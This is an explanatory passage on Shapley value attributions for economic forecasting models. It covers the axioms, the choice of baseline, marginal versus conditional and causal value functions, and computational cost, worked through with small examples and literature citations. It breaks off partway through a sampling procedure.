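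Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a gain among the players who achieved it together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. A group of employees is a coalition, and the value function $v$ gives the profit that each coalition would make.

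Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the profit that their arrival adds. The credit then depends on the order. If a restaurant needs both a cook and a waiter to earn anything, whoever arrives second gets credit for everything. Shapley's solution is to average the credit over all possible orders. For player $j$ among a set $N$ of $n$ players, this gives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

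The term in square brackets is what $j$ adds on joining coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$. There are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the players after $j$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, applies the rule to a parliament of 100 seats where a bill needs 51 votes. One party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. If the parties join a coalition in random order, the large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it joins third or fourth out of six. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/3, and the five small parties get 2/15 each.

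### From players to predictors

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied Shapley values to the output of statistical models. The players are the predictors, and the gain is the difference between the model's output when all their values are known and its average output when none are.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko were trying to fix a flaw in earlier methods, which hid one predictor at a time and recorded how the output changed. Suppose a model's output is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and both are. Hiding either input changes nothing, because the other still guarantees a 1, so the earlier methods assigned both a contribution of zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also consider hiding both inputs, which gives an average output of 0.75 if each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Whichever input is revealed first raises the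 output to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input gets half of the 0.25 increase. A forecaster who hides one price index at a time would have the same problem with a model that raises its inflation forecast when either of two indices is high.

To compute Shapley values for a forecast, we need $v(S)$ for every coalition of predictors. One rule is to keep today's values for the predictors in $S$, take the other predictors' values from each past date in turn, and average the forecasts. With $m$ past dates,

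$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \hat f(x_S, x_{t,-S})$$

This is the partial dependence calculation with several predictors overwritten at once. If $S$ contains one predictor, $v(S)$ is the height of its partial dependence plot at today's value. When predictors are correlated, other reasonable ways to fill in the missing values can give different results.

Most forecasters know the approach as SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing methods all explain an output as a constant plus one number for each predictor, and argued that Shapley values are the only such numbers with a few desirable properties. The constant is the average forecast, which is the model's output when no predictor is known. Chen and colleagues call the accompanying package, shap,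 the most famous for this purpose. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with one rule for handling missing predictors but suggested a simpler rule for computing it, so two sets of "SHAP values" for the same forecast may measure different things.

### Splitting the forecast of 7

Suppose that $e$ and $g$ are independent, with mean 0. If we know neither, the forecast is the average, 2. If we know only that $e = 2$, the terms that contain $g$ average to zero and the forecast is 4. If we know only that $g = 2$, it is 3. If we know both, it is 7. We can learn $e$ first or $g$ first.

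| Order in which the values become known | Credit to $e$ | Credit to $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations, then tightness | 4 − 2 = 2 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Tightness, then expectations | 7 − 3 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

The Shapley values are 3 for expectations and 2 for tightness, which add up to 7 − 2 = 5. The predictor that becomes known second gets the whole 2-point interaction. Each predictor is second in one of the two orders, so averaging gives each half of the interaction.

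Two simpler methods miscount the interaction. If we credit each predictor with what it adds when no other predictor is known, we get 2 and 1, which leaves out the interaction. If we credit each with what the forecast loses when only that predictor is hidden, we get 4 and 3, which counts the interaction twice.

### Four properties that determine the split

The Shapley value has four properties, and each has a meaning for forecasts.

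Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the forecast minus the baseline, which is the reference forecast (here the average). This holds because, in any order of arrival, the successive changes lead from the baseline to the forecast and so add up to the difference.

The null player property gives zero to a predictor that does not change the output of any coalition. With the value function above, a predictor that the fitted model never uses gets zero. The reverse does not hold, because tightness gets zero in a month with $g = 0$ even though the model uses it.

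Symmetry means that two predictors get the same attribution if they add the same amount to every coalition. For example, the order of their columns in the dataset cannot affect their attributions.

Additivity means that if a forecast is the sum of two models' forecasts, each predictor's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two models. The same holds for averages, so a predictor's Shapley value for a random forest is the average of its Shapley values for the trees.

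Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule with all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline the argument, which also explains where the half comes from. Subtracting the baseline from every coalition's value gives the empty coalition a value of zero. Any value function is then a sum of simple games, one for each group of predictors. Each game assigns a fixed amount to coalitions that contain the whole group and zero to the others. For the forecast of 7, the amounts are 2 for $e$ alone, 1 for $g$ alone, and 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 for the pair. In each game, predictors outside the group add nothing, so they must get zero. Those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the amount equally. By additivity, a predictor's total is the sum of its shares over all the games. The four properties therefore determine every share,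 and expectations get 2 + 2/2 = 3.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead started by defining a predictor's attribution as an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, and then proved that this is the Shapley value. They justify equal shares by noting that the interaction would not exist without each predictor. This shows that each predictor is necessary, but not that the shares should be equal. If $e = 4$ and $g = 1$, the interaction is again 2 points and each predictor again gets 1, although expectations are four standard deviations above normal and tightness is only one. One might reasonably give more credit to the more unusual predictor.

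Without symmetry, the other three properties allow many splits. A rule that always gave expectations 70 percent of the interaction would satisfy them, and so would one that always revealed expectations first, which gives 2 and 3. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result mistakenly treats symmetry as redundant given local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness gives zero to absent inputs. Consistency means that a predictor's attribution cannot fall if the model changes so that the predictor adds at least as much to every coalition as before. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the output is the product of three inputs, all equal to 1. Revealing them in a fixed order satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties but gives the whole credit to the last input,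 while the Shapley value gives each a third. The theorem holds if symmetry is added, so the method assumes the equal division of interactions rather than deriving it from the data.

### Where Shapley values and partial dependence agree

For an additive model there is no interaction to divide, and the Shapley value equals the partial dependence minus its average. To prove this, write the model as

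$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

and let $\bar f_k$ be the average of $f_k$ over the data. In coalition $S$, the known predictors contribute their own terms and the missing ones contribute averages:

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{k \in S} f_k(x_k) + \sum_{k \notin S} \bar f_k$$

When predictor $j$ joins a coalition, $f_j(x_j)$ replaces $\bar f_j$ and everything else stays the same. The forecast changes by $f_j(x_j) - \bar f_j$ for every coalition, so the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders, equals this change. The partial dependence plot for $x_j$ is $f_j$ plus a constant, so subtracting the plot's average from its value at $x_j$ gives the same number.

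In a linear model, $f_j(x_j) = b_jx_j$, and the Shapley value is $b_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$, the predictor's usual contribution in a linear regression. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula but add the contributions to the model's intercept. The contributions should be added to the average forecast, because they are measured from the predictors' means.

The two methods differ when predictors interact. The centred partial dependence is $v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the change when predictor $j$ is the first to become known. The Shapley value gives this change a weight of $1/n$, which is one half in the small model and 1/122 in a model with 122 predictors. The remaining weight goes to the changes when at least one other predictor is already known.

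Suppose expectations are at 2 in each of the three months from the partial dependence example. The Shapley value of expectations is $e + 0.25eg$.

| Month | $g$ | Forecast | Centred partial dependence of $e$ | Shapley value of $e$ | Shapley value of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Partial dependence gives expectations the same 2 points in every month, while the Shapley value varies with the labour market. But the Shapley value does not give the effect of changing expectations in a particular month. In month A the labour market is so slack that the forecast is 1 whatever the value of $e$, yet expectations get a credit of +1. This credit is an average over the two orders in which the variables can become known. If expectations become known first, they raise the forecast by 2, because the slack in the labour market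 is not yet known. If they become known second, they add nothing. The month's ICE curve shows how far the forecast would fall if expectations returned to normal. It is flat, so the forecast would not fall.

### Choosing the baseline

So far the baseline has been the average forecast, which is useful for explaining why this month's forecast is unusual. Forecasters also have to explain why a forecast differs from the previous one. For that, they can use the earlier date as the reference and give missing predictors the values they had then.

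Suppose that $e$ and $g$ were both 1 at the previous date, when the forecast was 4. Changing only expectations to 2 gives 5.5, changing only tightness to 2 gives 5, and changing both gives 7. Expectations add 1.5 if they change first and 2 if they change second, so their Shapley value is 1.75. Tightness adds 1 or 1.5, which averages 1.25. The two values sum to 3, the rise in the forecast since the previous date. The forecast of 7 can therefore be split into 3 and 2 or into 1.75 and 1.25, and both splits are correct because they compare it with different baselines. The forecasts for both dates have to come from the same fitted model. If the forecaster re-estimated it in between, part of the change in the published forecast comes from the new estimates and can't be attributed to any predictor.

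Computing Shapley values from the average at each date and subtracting them gives the same answer in this example as measuring directly from the previous date, but in general it doesn't. Suppose that at the previous date $e$ was 0 and $g$ was already 2, so that the forecast was 3. Only expectations have changed since, so measuring directly from the previous date attributes all 4 points of the rise to them. Measured from the average, the Shapley values of expectations and tightness were 0 and 1 then and are 3 and 2 now. Subtracting therefore attributes 3 points to expectations and 1 to tightness, even though tightness hasn't changed, because the interaction has grown and tightness gets half of it.

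The reference can also reflect what the reader can change. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant. If the reference person is the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. A central bank could hold oil prices at today's value in the reference, so that the attributions cover only domestic predictors.

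Many programs use zero as the reference value for every predictor, but zero can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a variable for gender. The attribution to being male is zero if the variable is 0 for men and −10 if it is 0 for women, although the two models make identical predictions. In macroeconomic data, zero means steady inflation for a price series that enters as the change in the inflation rate, but for the unemployment rate it is a value that never occurs. Setting every predictor to its mean avoids this problem, but in a nonlinear model the forecast at the means is usually not the average forecast. With a correlation of 0.8 between $e$ and $g$, for example, the small model forecasts 2 at the means and 2.4 on average.

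Using the average forecast as the baseline removes the need to pick one reference date. Chen and colleagues explain that, with the value function used here, this gives the same Shapley values as measuring from each past date and averaging the results. The forecaster still has to decide which past dates to include. Starting in 1990 instead of 1960, for example, leaves out the high inflation of the 1970s.

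### Is the split fair?

Shapley values are often called fair because no other rule has all four properties. Shapley's problem was about people, who can have a claim to a share of what they helped to produce. Predictors can't, so for a forecast the properties have to be justified by their usefulness to the reader. Even in game theory, fairness is only one interpretation. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game.

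Efficiency and the null player property are easy to defend, because a reader expects the parts to add up to the whole and would be misled if an unused predictor got credit. Additivity is harder to justify. Serrano says that it has "a lower normative content" than the others and that its purpose is to keep the solution simple to compute. But H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is still the unique solution if additivity and the null player property are replaced by marginality, meaning that a player's share depends only on what that player adds to each coalition. Marginality makes sense for forecasts, because if a predictor adds the same amounts to every coalition in two different models, it's hard to see why its attribution should differ.

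Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace additivity with a requirement that no group of players can gain by reallocating value among its own subgroups or by reducing what it produces. They arrive at the same formula, but their argument matters more for people than for predictors, which cannot act strategically. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the properties need to hold only for the game in question, its subgames (the same game with fewer players), and the sums and differences of these. The uniqueness result is therefore relevant even to a forecaster who has one model and one date to explain.

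These results make the Shapley value less arbitrary than if additivity were its only justification. But they all assume symmetry, so none gives an independent reason to split the interaction in half.

Uniqueness also holds only for a given value function. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that the theorem doesn't help to choose one, and that different choices can give very different attributions for the same model. They also point out that a predictor such as inflation can take many values, while a player in Shapley's game is either present or absent. If we impose the four properties on the model itself instead of a table of coalition values, infinitely many methods satisfy them. One is integrated gradients, which moves all predictors together in small steps from the reference to today's values and adds up each predictor's effects along the way. For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with $x_1 = 5$,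 $x_2 = 1$ and a reference of zero for both, Shapley values attribute 170 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$, while integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36.

The forecaster also decides what counts as a player. If a forecast contains the product of three predictors, all equal to 1, and the reference is zero, each predictor gets a third of the credit for the product. If two of them form a single player, that pair and the remaining predictor each get half.

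Shapley values also depend on whether they explain a probability, its log odds or the resulting yes-or-no decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that this choice can change the sign of an attribution and which predictor ranks first. Suppose that the log odds of a recession are −3 at the baseline, and that falling house prices add 2 and an inverted yield curve adds 3. On that scale the model is additive, and house prices get 40 percent of the credit. The probability of a recession is about 5 percent at the baseline, 27 percent with falling house prices alone, 50 percent with an inverted yield curve alone and 88 percent with both, so the two predictors interact on the probability scale. House prices then get 30 of the 83 percentage points, or 36 percent. If the decision maker will read the forecast as a probability, it makes sense to compute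 the attributions in probabilities as well.

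## Deciding what a missing predictor means

Shapley values require the model's output for every coalition, including those in which most predictors are missing. But a fitted model needs a value for every predictor it uses. The value function has to supply the missing values, and the attributions depend on how it does so. The previous section drew the missing values from all past dates, regardless of today's known values. This is uncontroversial when predictors are independent, but macroeconomic series move together.

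### Two value functions

The method used so far is the marginal value function:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right]$$

Here $x_S$ holds today's values of the known predictors, and the average runs over the overall distribution of the missing ones, $X_{-S}$. The conditional value function averages only over values that the missing predictors take when the known ones are at today's values:

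$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{-S}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Many papers call the marginal function "interventional" and the conditional function "observational". As *shapr* (2025) points out, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional function and give the marginal one as a simpler rule for computing it.

Suppose that in the small model $e$ and $g$ are normally distributed with correlation 0.8, and both are now at 2. The forecast is 7 and the average forecast is 2.4. When only expectations are known, the marginal function still gives 4, because it averages over all labour markets, slack and tight. The conditional function averages over the labour markets that usually accompany expectations of 2, where tightness averages 1.6, so it gives 2 + 2 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 6.4.

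| Value function | Nothing known | Only $e$ known | Only $g$ known | Both known | Credit to $e$ | Credit to $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Conditional | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The marginal credit to expectations is the average of 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 and 7 − 3 = 4. The conditional credit is the average of 6.4 − 2.4 = 4 and 7 − 6.2 = 0.8. In both rows the credits add up to 4.6. The conditional credits are closer together because each predictor contains most of the information in the other. Whichever predictor becomes known first gets most of the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders.

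The marginal function breaks the link between known and missing predictors but keeps the links among the missing ones, because it takes all their values from the same past date. Some programs draw each missing predictor separately, a variant that Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call "joint-marginal". In the small model this removes the correlation, so the baseline falls from 2.4 to 2 and the credits become 3 and 2, as if the predictors were independent.

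### Credit for a predictor the model never uses

The two functions differ more when the model ignores one of the predictors. Let the forecast be $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ is inflation in the consumer price index. A second index, $x_2$, is in the dataset but not in the equation. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both currently equal 1.

Under the marginal function, learning $x_2$ never changes the expected output, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the conditional function, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$, and hence the expected output, from 0 to 0.9. So $x_2$ gets 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Its credit is the average, 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for $x_1$.

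The unused index can get more credit than the one that determines the forecast. If $x_1$ is 0.5 and $x_2$ is 1, an ordinary combination at this correlation, the forecast is 0.5, and the conditional credits are 0.05 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$. The credit for $x_2$ is so large because someone who saw only that index would have expected a forecast of 0.9.

This is consistent with the null player property, which gives zero to a predictor that adds nothing to any coalition. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the property applies to the value function, not the model. The second index isn't a null player because it adds 0.9 to the empty coalition, even though the equation doesn't contain it. Similarly, Sundararajan and Najmi found that in a linear model of diabetes that used three of ten predictors, the conditional version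 also gave credit to the other seven.

### The argument for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues start from the question of which inputs are responsible for a program's output. They separate the features of the real world from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. Actual inflation may be tied to actual wages, but a person can type any inflation figure into the model and leave the wage figure alone. The program's inputs cause its output, and setting some of them does nothing to the others. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting $X_S$ instead of observing it, this gives

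$$E\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = E\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right]$$

with $Y$ standing for the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. It follows without any assumption about how the economy works, because the only causal claim is that inputs determine outputs. On this view Lundberg and Lee's computational shortcut was the correct definition all along, and attempts to replace it with better conditional estimates are a mistake.

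The conclusion follows if the reader wants to know about the program. Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models. They treated coefficient times deviation from the mean as the true attribution and found that the marginal version came closer to it. But for a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals that product whatever the correlations, so the comparison assumes that the marginal version is right and can't settle whether the reader should want to know about the program.

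Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference date and accept the marginal version when none stands out. They add a practical objection to the conditional version. With continuous data, today's value of a predictor may never have occurred before. If the analyst looks for exact matches, today is then the only matching date, and the average output given any one predictor equals today's forecast. Every predictor gets the same credit, which would be 2.3 each in the small model. To avoid this, the analyst has to smooth the data or model the dependence, and the attributions change with the method.

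The main difficulty with the marginal version is that it runs the model on inputs that could not occur. Partial dependence plots have this problem when they overwrite one predictor, and Shapley values make it worse. For a coalition of 61 out of 122 predictors, the marginal function combines today's values for half the predictors with values from, say, March 1975 for the other half. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 readings of a single hidden quantity and made one case in a hundred an outlier whose first five readings contradicted the other fifteen. An outlier detector classified every case correctly, but the marginal version failed to rank those five readings highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds when there was more. The combined rows were often outliers themselves, so the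 detector flagged them too.

That case is unusually hard because a detector of odd combinations is bound to respond to splicing, though an indicator of financial stress could have the same problem. A defender of the marginal version can reply that the model's output for odd inputs is a fact about the model. This reply works well for a linear equation, which holds everywhere by construction, but it is weaker for a forest or a neural network, whose behaviour far from the data depends largely on incidental details of estimation.

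### The argument for the conditional version

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead define $v(S)$ as the best guess of the forecast by someone who knows only the predictors in $S$. If "best" means the smallest expected squared error, that guess is the conditional expectation of the forecast given those predictors. Someone who knows that expectations are high, and that this usually goes with a tight labour market, would ignore information by assuming an average labour market. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports a related argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability.

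Aas and colleagues treat a missing predictor as one whose value the reader doesn't know, while Janzing and colleagues treat it as one that the experimenter has not set. Both definitions are coherent, and each leads to its own value function. Aas and colleagues assume their own definition is correct when they warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and Janzing and colleagues do the same in their experiments.

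Frye and colleagues also argue for conditional attributions by comparing models with identical forecasts. The earlier equations $0.6x_1$, $0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2$ and $0.9x_1 - 0.3x_2$ give the same forecasts when the two predictors always have equal values. If both are now one unit above their means, the marginal attributions are 0.6 and 0 for the first equation, 0.3 and 0.3 for the second, and 0.9 and −0.3 for the third. The conditional attributions are 0.3 and 0.3 for all three. Since the equations fit the data equally well, a forecaster might not want the explanation to depend on which one the estimation happened to pick. *InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise argues that the marginal version overemphasises the algebraic form of the model.

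The same property makes it possible to hide a model's behaviour. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it using a penalty on dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of the data, but the marginal attribution to sex fell to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

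However, the three equations would give different forecasts if the two series diverged, as sometimes happens when a past correlation breaks down or a statistical agency revises one series without the other. A forecaster who worries about such events needs to know which equation the model uses.

Frye and colleagues also show what the conditional version measures when the model is very good. If $f$ is the true expected outcome given all predictors, averaging it over the missing ones gives the expected outcome given the known ones:

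$$E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] = E\left[y \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

In other words, $v(S)$ is the forecast an ideal model restricted to the predictors in $S$ would make. They checked this with survey data on drug use, training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no predictors. The average accuracy each predictor added across these forests agreed with its conditional attribution in the single forest trained on all ten.

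The main objection is still that conditional attributions give credit to predictors the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness might conclude that it uses a variable it doesn't contain. They also construct a case where the output is $100x + y$ and only three combinations occur, equally often: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With $x$ at 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the conditional credit to $y$ falls from about +16 to −8. This happens because $y = 0$ only occurs with $x = 1$ in these data, so learning that $y = 0$ raises the expected output. They report that additivity fails too, but it fails only when each model's attributions cover just the predictors in that model. If all models have the same list of players, conditional attributions add up as usual, including across the trees of a forest.

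Defenders of the conditional version reply that the credit measures information. The second price index gets 0.45 because someone who knew it could have predicted most of the forecast. This is true of the data, though not of the equation. The credits also depend on which series the analyst lists as players, which is a harder problem. If 20 price series were exact copies and the model used only one, each would get a twentieth of the credit. A series would look unimportant just because agencies publish many others like it. Treating near-copies as a single group avoids this.

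### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version depends on the application. They were partly responding to Elizabeth Kumar and coauthors, who considered the existence of two versions a basic flaw of Shapley attribution.

Their example of being "true to the model" is again a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a lending website, and ranked each applicant's predictors by attribution. They then set as many as ten predictors to their means, in order of rank, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was certain in advance, because in a model that is linear on the log-odds scale, a predictor's marginal attribution is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that predictor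 is set to its mean. The example still shows why an applicant should prefer marginal attributions, since changing a predictor the model doesn't use cannot lower the predicted risk.

To illustrate "true to the data", they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep one of several correlated predictors. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A researcher looking for genes to test doesn't care which of two correlated genes the lasso kept, so a rule that gives unused predictors zero attribution is unhelpful.

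Marginal attributions did about as well as conditional ones once Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated predictors. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional attributions took six hours. A forecaster can therefore share credit among similar series through the choice of model, at least when the model is linear.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, reject the label "true to the data", because conditional attributions depend on the model as well. They split each conditional attribution into a direct part, from setting the predictor while the distribution of the missing ones stays as it was, and a part that comes from what the predictor reveals about the missing ones. For the two price indices, the credit of 0.55 to $x_1$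 is all direct and the 0.45 to $x_2$ is all dependence, so the reader can see at once that the equation ignores $x_2$. In the small model the result is less obvious:

| Predictor | Direct part | Part through dependence | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations $e$ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Tightness $g$ | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The direct parts are smaller than the marginal credits of 2.8 and 1.8 because a predictor that becomes known second adds less when the first has already provided much of the same information.

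### Adding causes from the real world

Neither version distinguishes between a labour market that raises expectations and one that merely moves with them. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a value function that does:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

The formula resembles the one from Janzing and colleagues, but here the intervention is in the world, not in the program. Setting one predictor changes the predictors it causes and does not affect the rest. If tightness raises expectations, setting $g$ to 2 moves $e$ to 1.6 on average, and the output is 6.2. Setting $e$ to 2 does not change $g$, and the output is 4.

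| What explains the correlation of 0.8 | Credit to $e$ | Credit to $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness raises expectations | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Expectations raise tightness | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| A third factor raises both | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Each raises the other | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The third row equals the marginal credits and the fourth the conditional ones. All four stories are consistent with the same joint distribution of $e$ and $g$, so data on the predictors can't be used to tell which is right. The analyst has to get the causal order from elsewhere. Heskes and colleagues need only a partial order, which can leave predictors unordered within groups, but the analyst must still say whether a common cause or mutual influence links the members of each group. For a panel of 122 macroeconomic series, economists would disagree about much of this.

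The approach is more convincing where the causal order is clear. Heskes and colleagues modelled daily bike rentals in Washington from season, weather and a time trend. For an October day and a December day, both at about 13 degrees, the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The marginal version explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. The causal version also credited the season, so it could reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

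A stricter variant uses only the orders in which causes become known before their effects. If tightness raises expectations, it attributes 3.8 to $g$ and 0.8 to $e$. Heskes and colleagues think this variant may suit predictors with a clear sequence in time, and lags of a single series have one. But it does not satisfy symmetry, and assuming a causal link can change the attributions even if the link has zero strength.

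### Which version a forecaster should use

A forecaster who is auditing the model's equation should use the marginal version. It can show, for example, whether the model relies on a series that agencies often revise, or whether a predictor that should be irrelevant has any effect. The audit is more reliable if the forecaster also checks how the model behaves on spliced inputs, because a large credit may come from forecasts for combinations of values that could never occur.

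A forecaster who wants to describe the information a forecast reflects, as in "the forecast is high mainly because of what the price data show", should use the conditional version, preferably for groups of series. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) estimates the conditional averages by regressing the forecasts on the known predictors. With hundreds of predictors and a few hundred months of data, these estimates will be rough. Neither version supports a claim that rising wages caused the forecast to rise. That claim requires a causal order, which the forecaster should publish with the attributions.

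A good choice of what a missing predictor means makes the explanation accurate, but it may not improve the decisions people base on it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed eight variants to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. No variant made their decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations made the reviewers more confident. They were making yes-or-no judgments about risk, and readers of an inflation forecast may behave differently.

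Both versions give the same attributions when predictors are independent, so computing both for a few dates shows how much the choice matters. If they differ on which group of series contributed most, the forecaster should report both and explain what each one measures.

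## Computing Shapley values and what it costs

Two predictors form four coalitions, and a forecaster can compute the Shapley values by hand. Each additional predictor doubles the number of coalitions, so 122 predictors form $2^{122}$, or about $5 \times 10^{36}$. A computer evaluating a billion coalitions per second would need more than $10^{20}$ years to get through them all.

Evaluating one coalition usually takes more than one forecast, because the marginal value function averages over past dates, called background rows. With 100 background rows, explaining the forecast for one date takes the following work.

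| Players | Coalitions | Forecasts for one date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 groups | 512 | 51,200 |
| 14 groups | 16,384 | 1.6 million |
| 20 predictors | 1.05 million | 105 million |
| 122 predictors | $5 \times 10^{36}$ | $5 \times 10^{38}$ |

Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 predictors. With the nine groups used in *Deep-$\pi^*$*, however, exact computation for 671 months takes about 34 million forecasts. A program that makes 100,000 forecasts per second finishes in under six minutes.

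This assumes one fitted model for all dates. A forecaster who re-estimates the model every month needs the same number of forecasts, plus 671 fits. The fits add 11 hours at one minute each, and nearly five days at ten minutes each. With few groups, fitting the models can therefore take far longer than explaining the forecasts.

### Which models have a shortcut

Computing Shapley values by going through every coalition is slow, but some models allow a faster method. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when predictors are independent, computing Shapley values is tractable exactly when computing the model's average forecast is.

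Half of the proof follows from efficiency. The Shapley values add up to the forecast minus the average forecast, so anyone who has them can work out the average. For the other half, take one predictor and let $r$ be the number of others. Set each of the others to today's value with probability $q$, and otherwise draw it from its history. The average forecast in this mixture is

$$(1-q)^r V_0 + q(1-q)^{r-1}V_1 + \dots + q^r V_r$$

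where $V_k$ is the sum of the values of all coalitions with $k$ members. Repeating the calculation for $r+1$ different values of $q$ gives $r+1$ linear equations, and solving them gives $V_0$ to $V_r$. The analyst does this once with the chosen predictor known and once with it missing. The Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size, so it needs nothing else.

The difficulty of computing Shapley values then depends on how easily one can average the model's forecasts. For a linear regression, one plugs in the predictors' means. For a regression tree with independent predictors, one multiplies the probabilities of the conditions that lead to each final group of dates (a leaf), then uses these products as weights to average the leaves' forecasts. A forest is an average of trees, so the same method works. Logistic regression is harder because it turns a weighted sum into a probability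 with an S-shaped curve. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that averaging its forecasts is at least as hard as counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums, a problem with no known fast method. The same applies to neural networks built from such curves. If a forecaster explains the log odds of a recession instead of its probability, logistic regression becomes linear and is easy to average.

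Economic predictors are not independent, so the choice of value function also affects how hard Shapley values are to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the tractability of the different versions. The table combines its results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues, for the case where the distribution of the predictors comes from past dates.

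| Model | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | tractable | hard |
| Trees, forests and boosting that forecast a number | tractable | hard |
| Forests and boosting that choose a category | hard | hard |
| Neural networks | hard | hard |

Shapley values are easier to compute for a random forest that forecasts inflation than for one that calls a recession by a majority vote of its trees. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues found that computing them is hard even when contributions are measured from a single reference date. Conditional Shapley values are hard to compute even for a linear regression, because the difficulty comes from the dependence between predictors. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends exact computation to tensor networks, a broader class than trees but one rarely used in economic forecasting.

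"Hard" describes how the computation required in the worst cases grows with the number of predictors. Computing 512 coalitions for a neural network is still feasible, and Shapley values are easy to compute for some large networks.

### Sampling the orders

For a model without a shortcut, the analyst can average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. The procedure needs no assumption about the model:

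1. Draw a random order of the predictors and a random background row.
2. Run the model on the background row.
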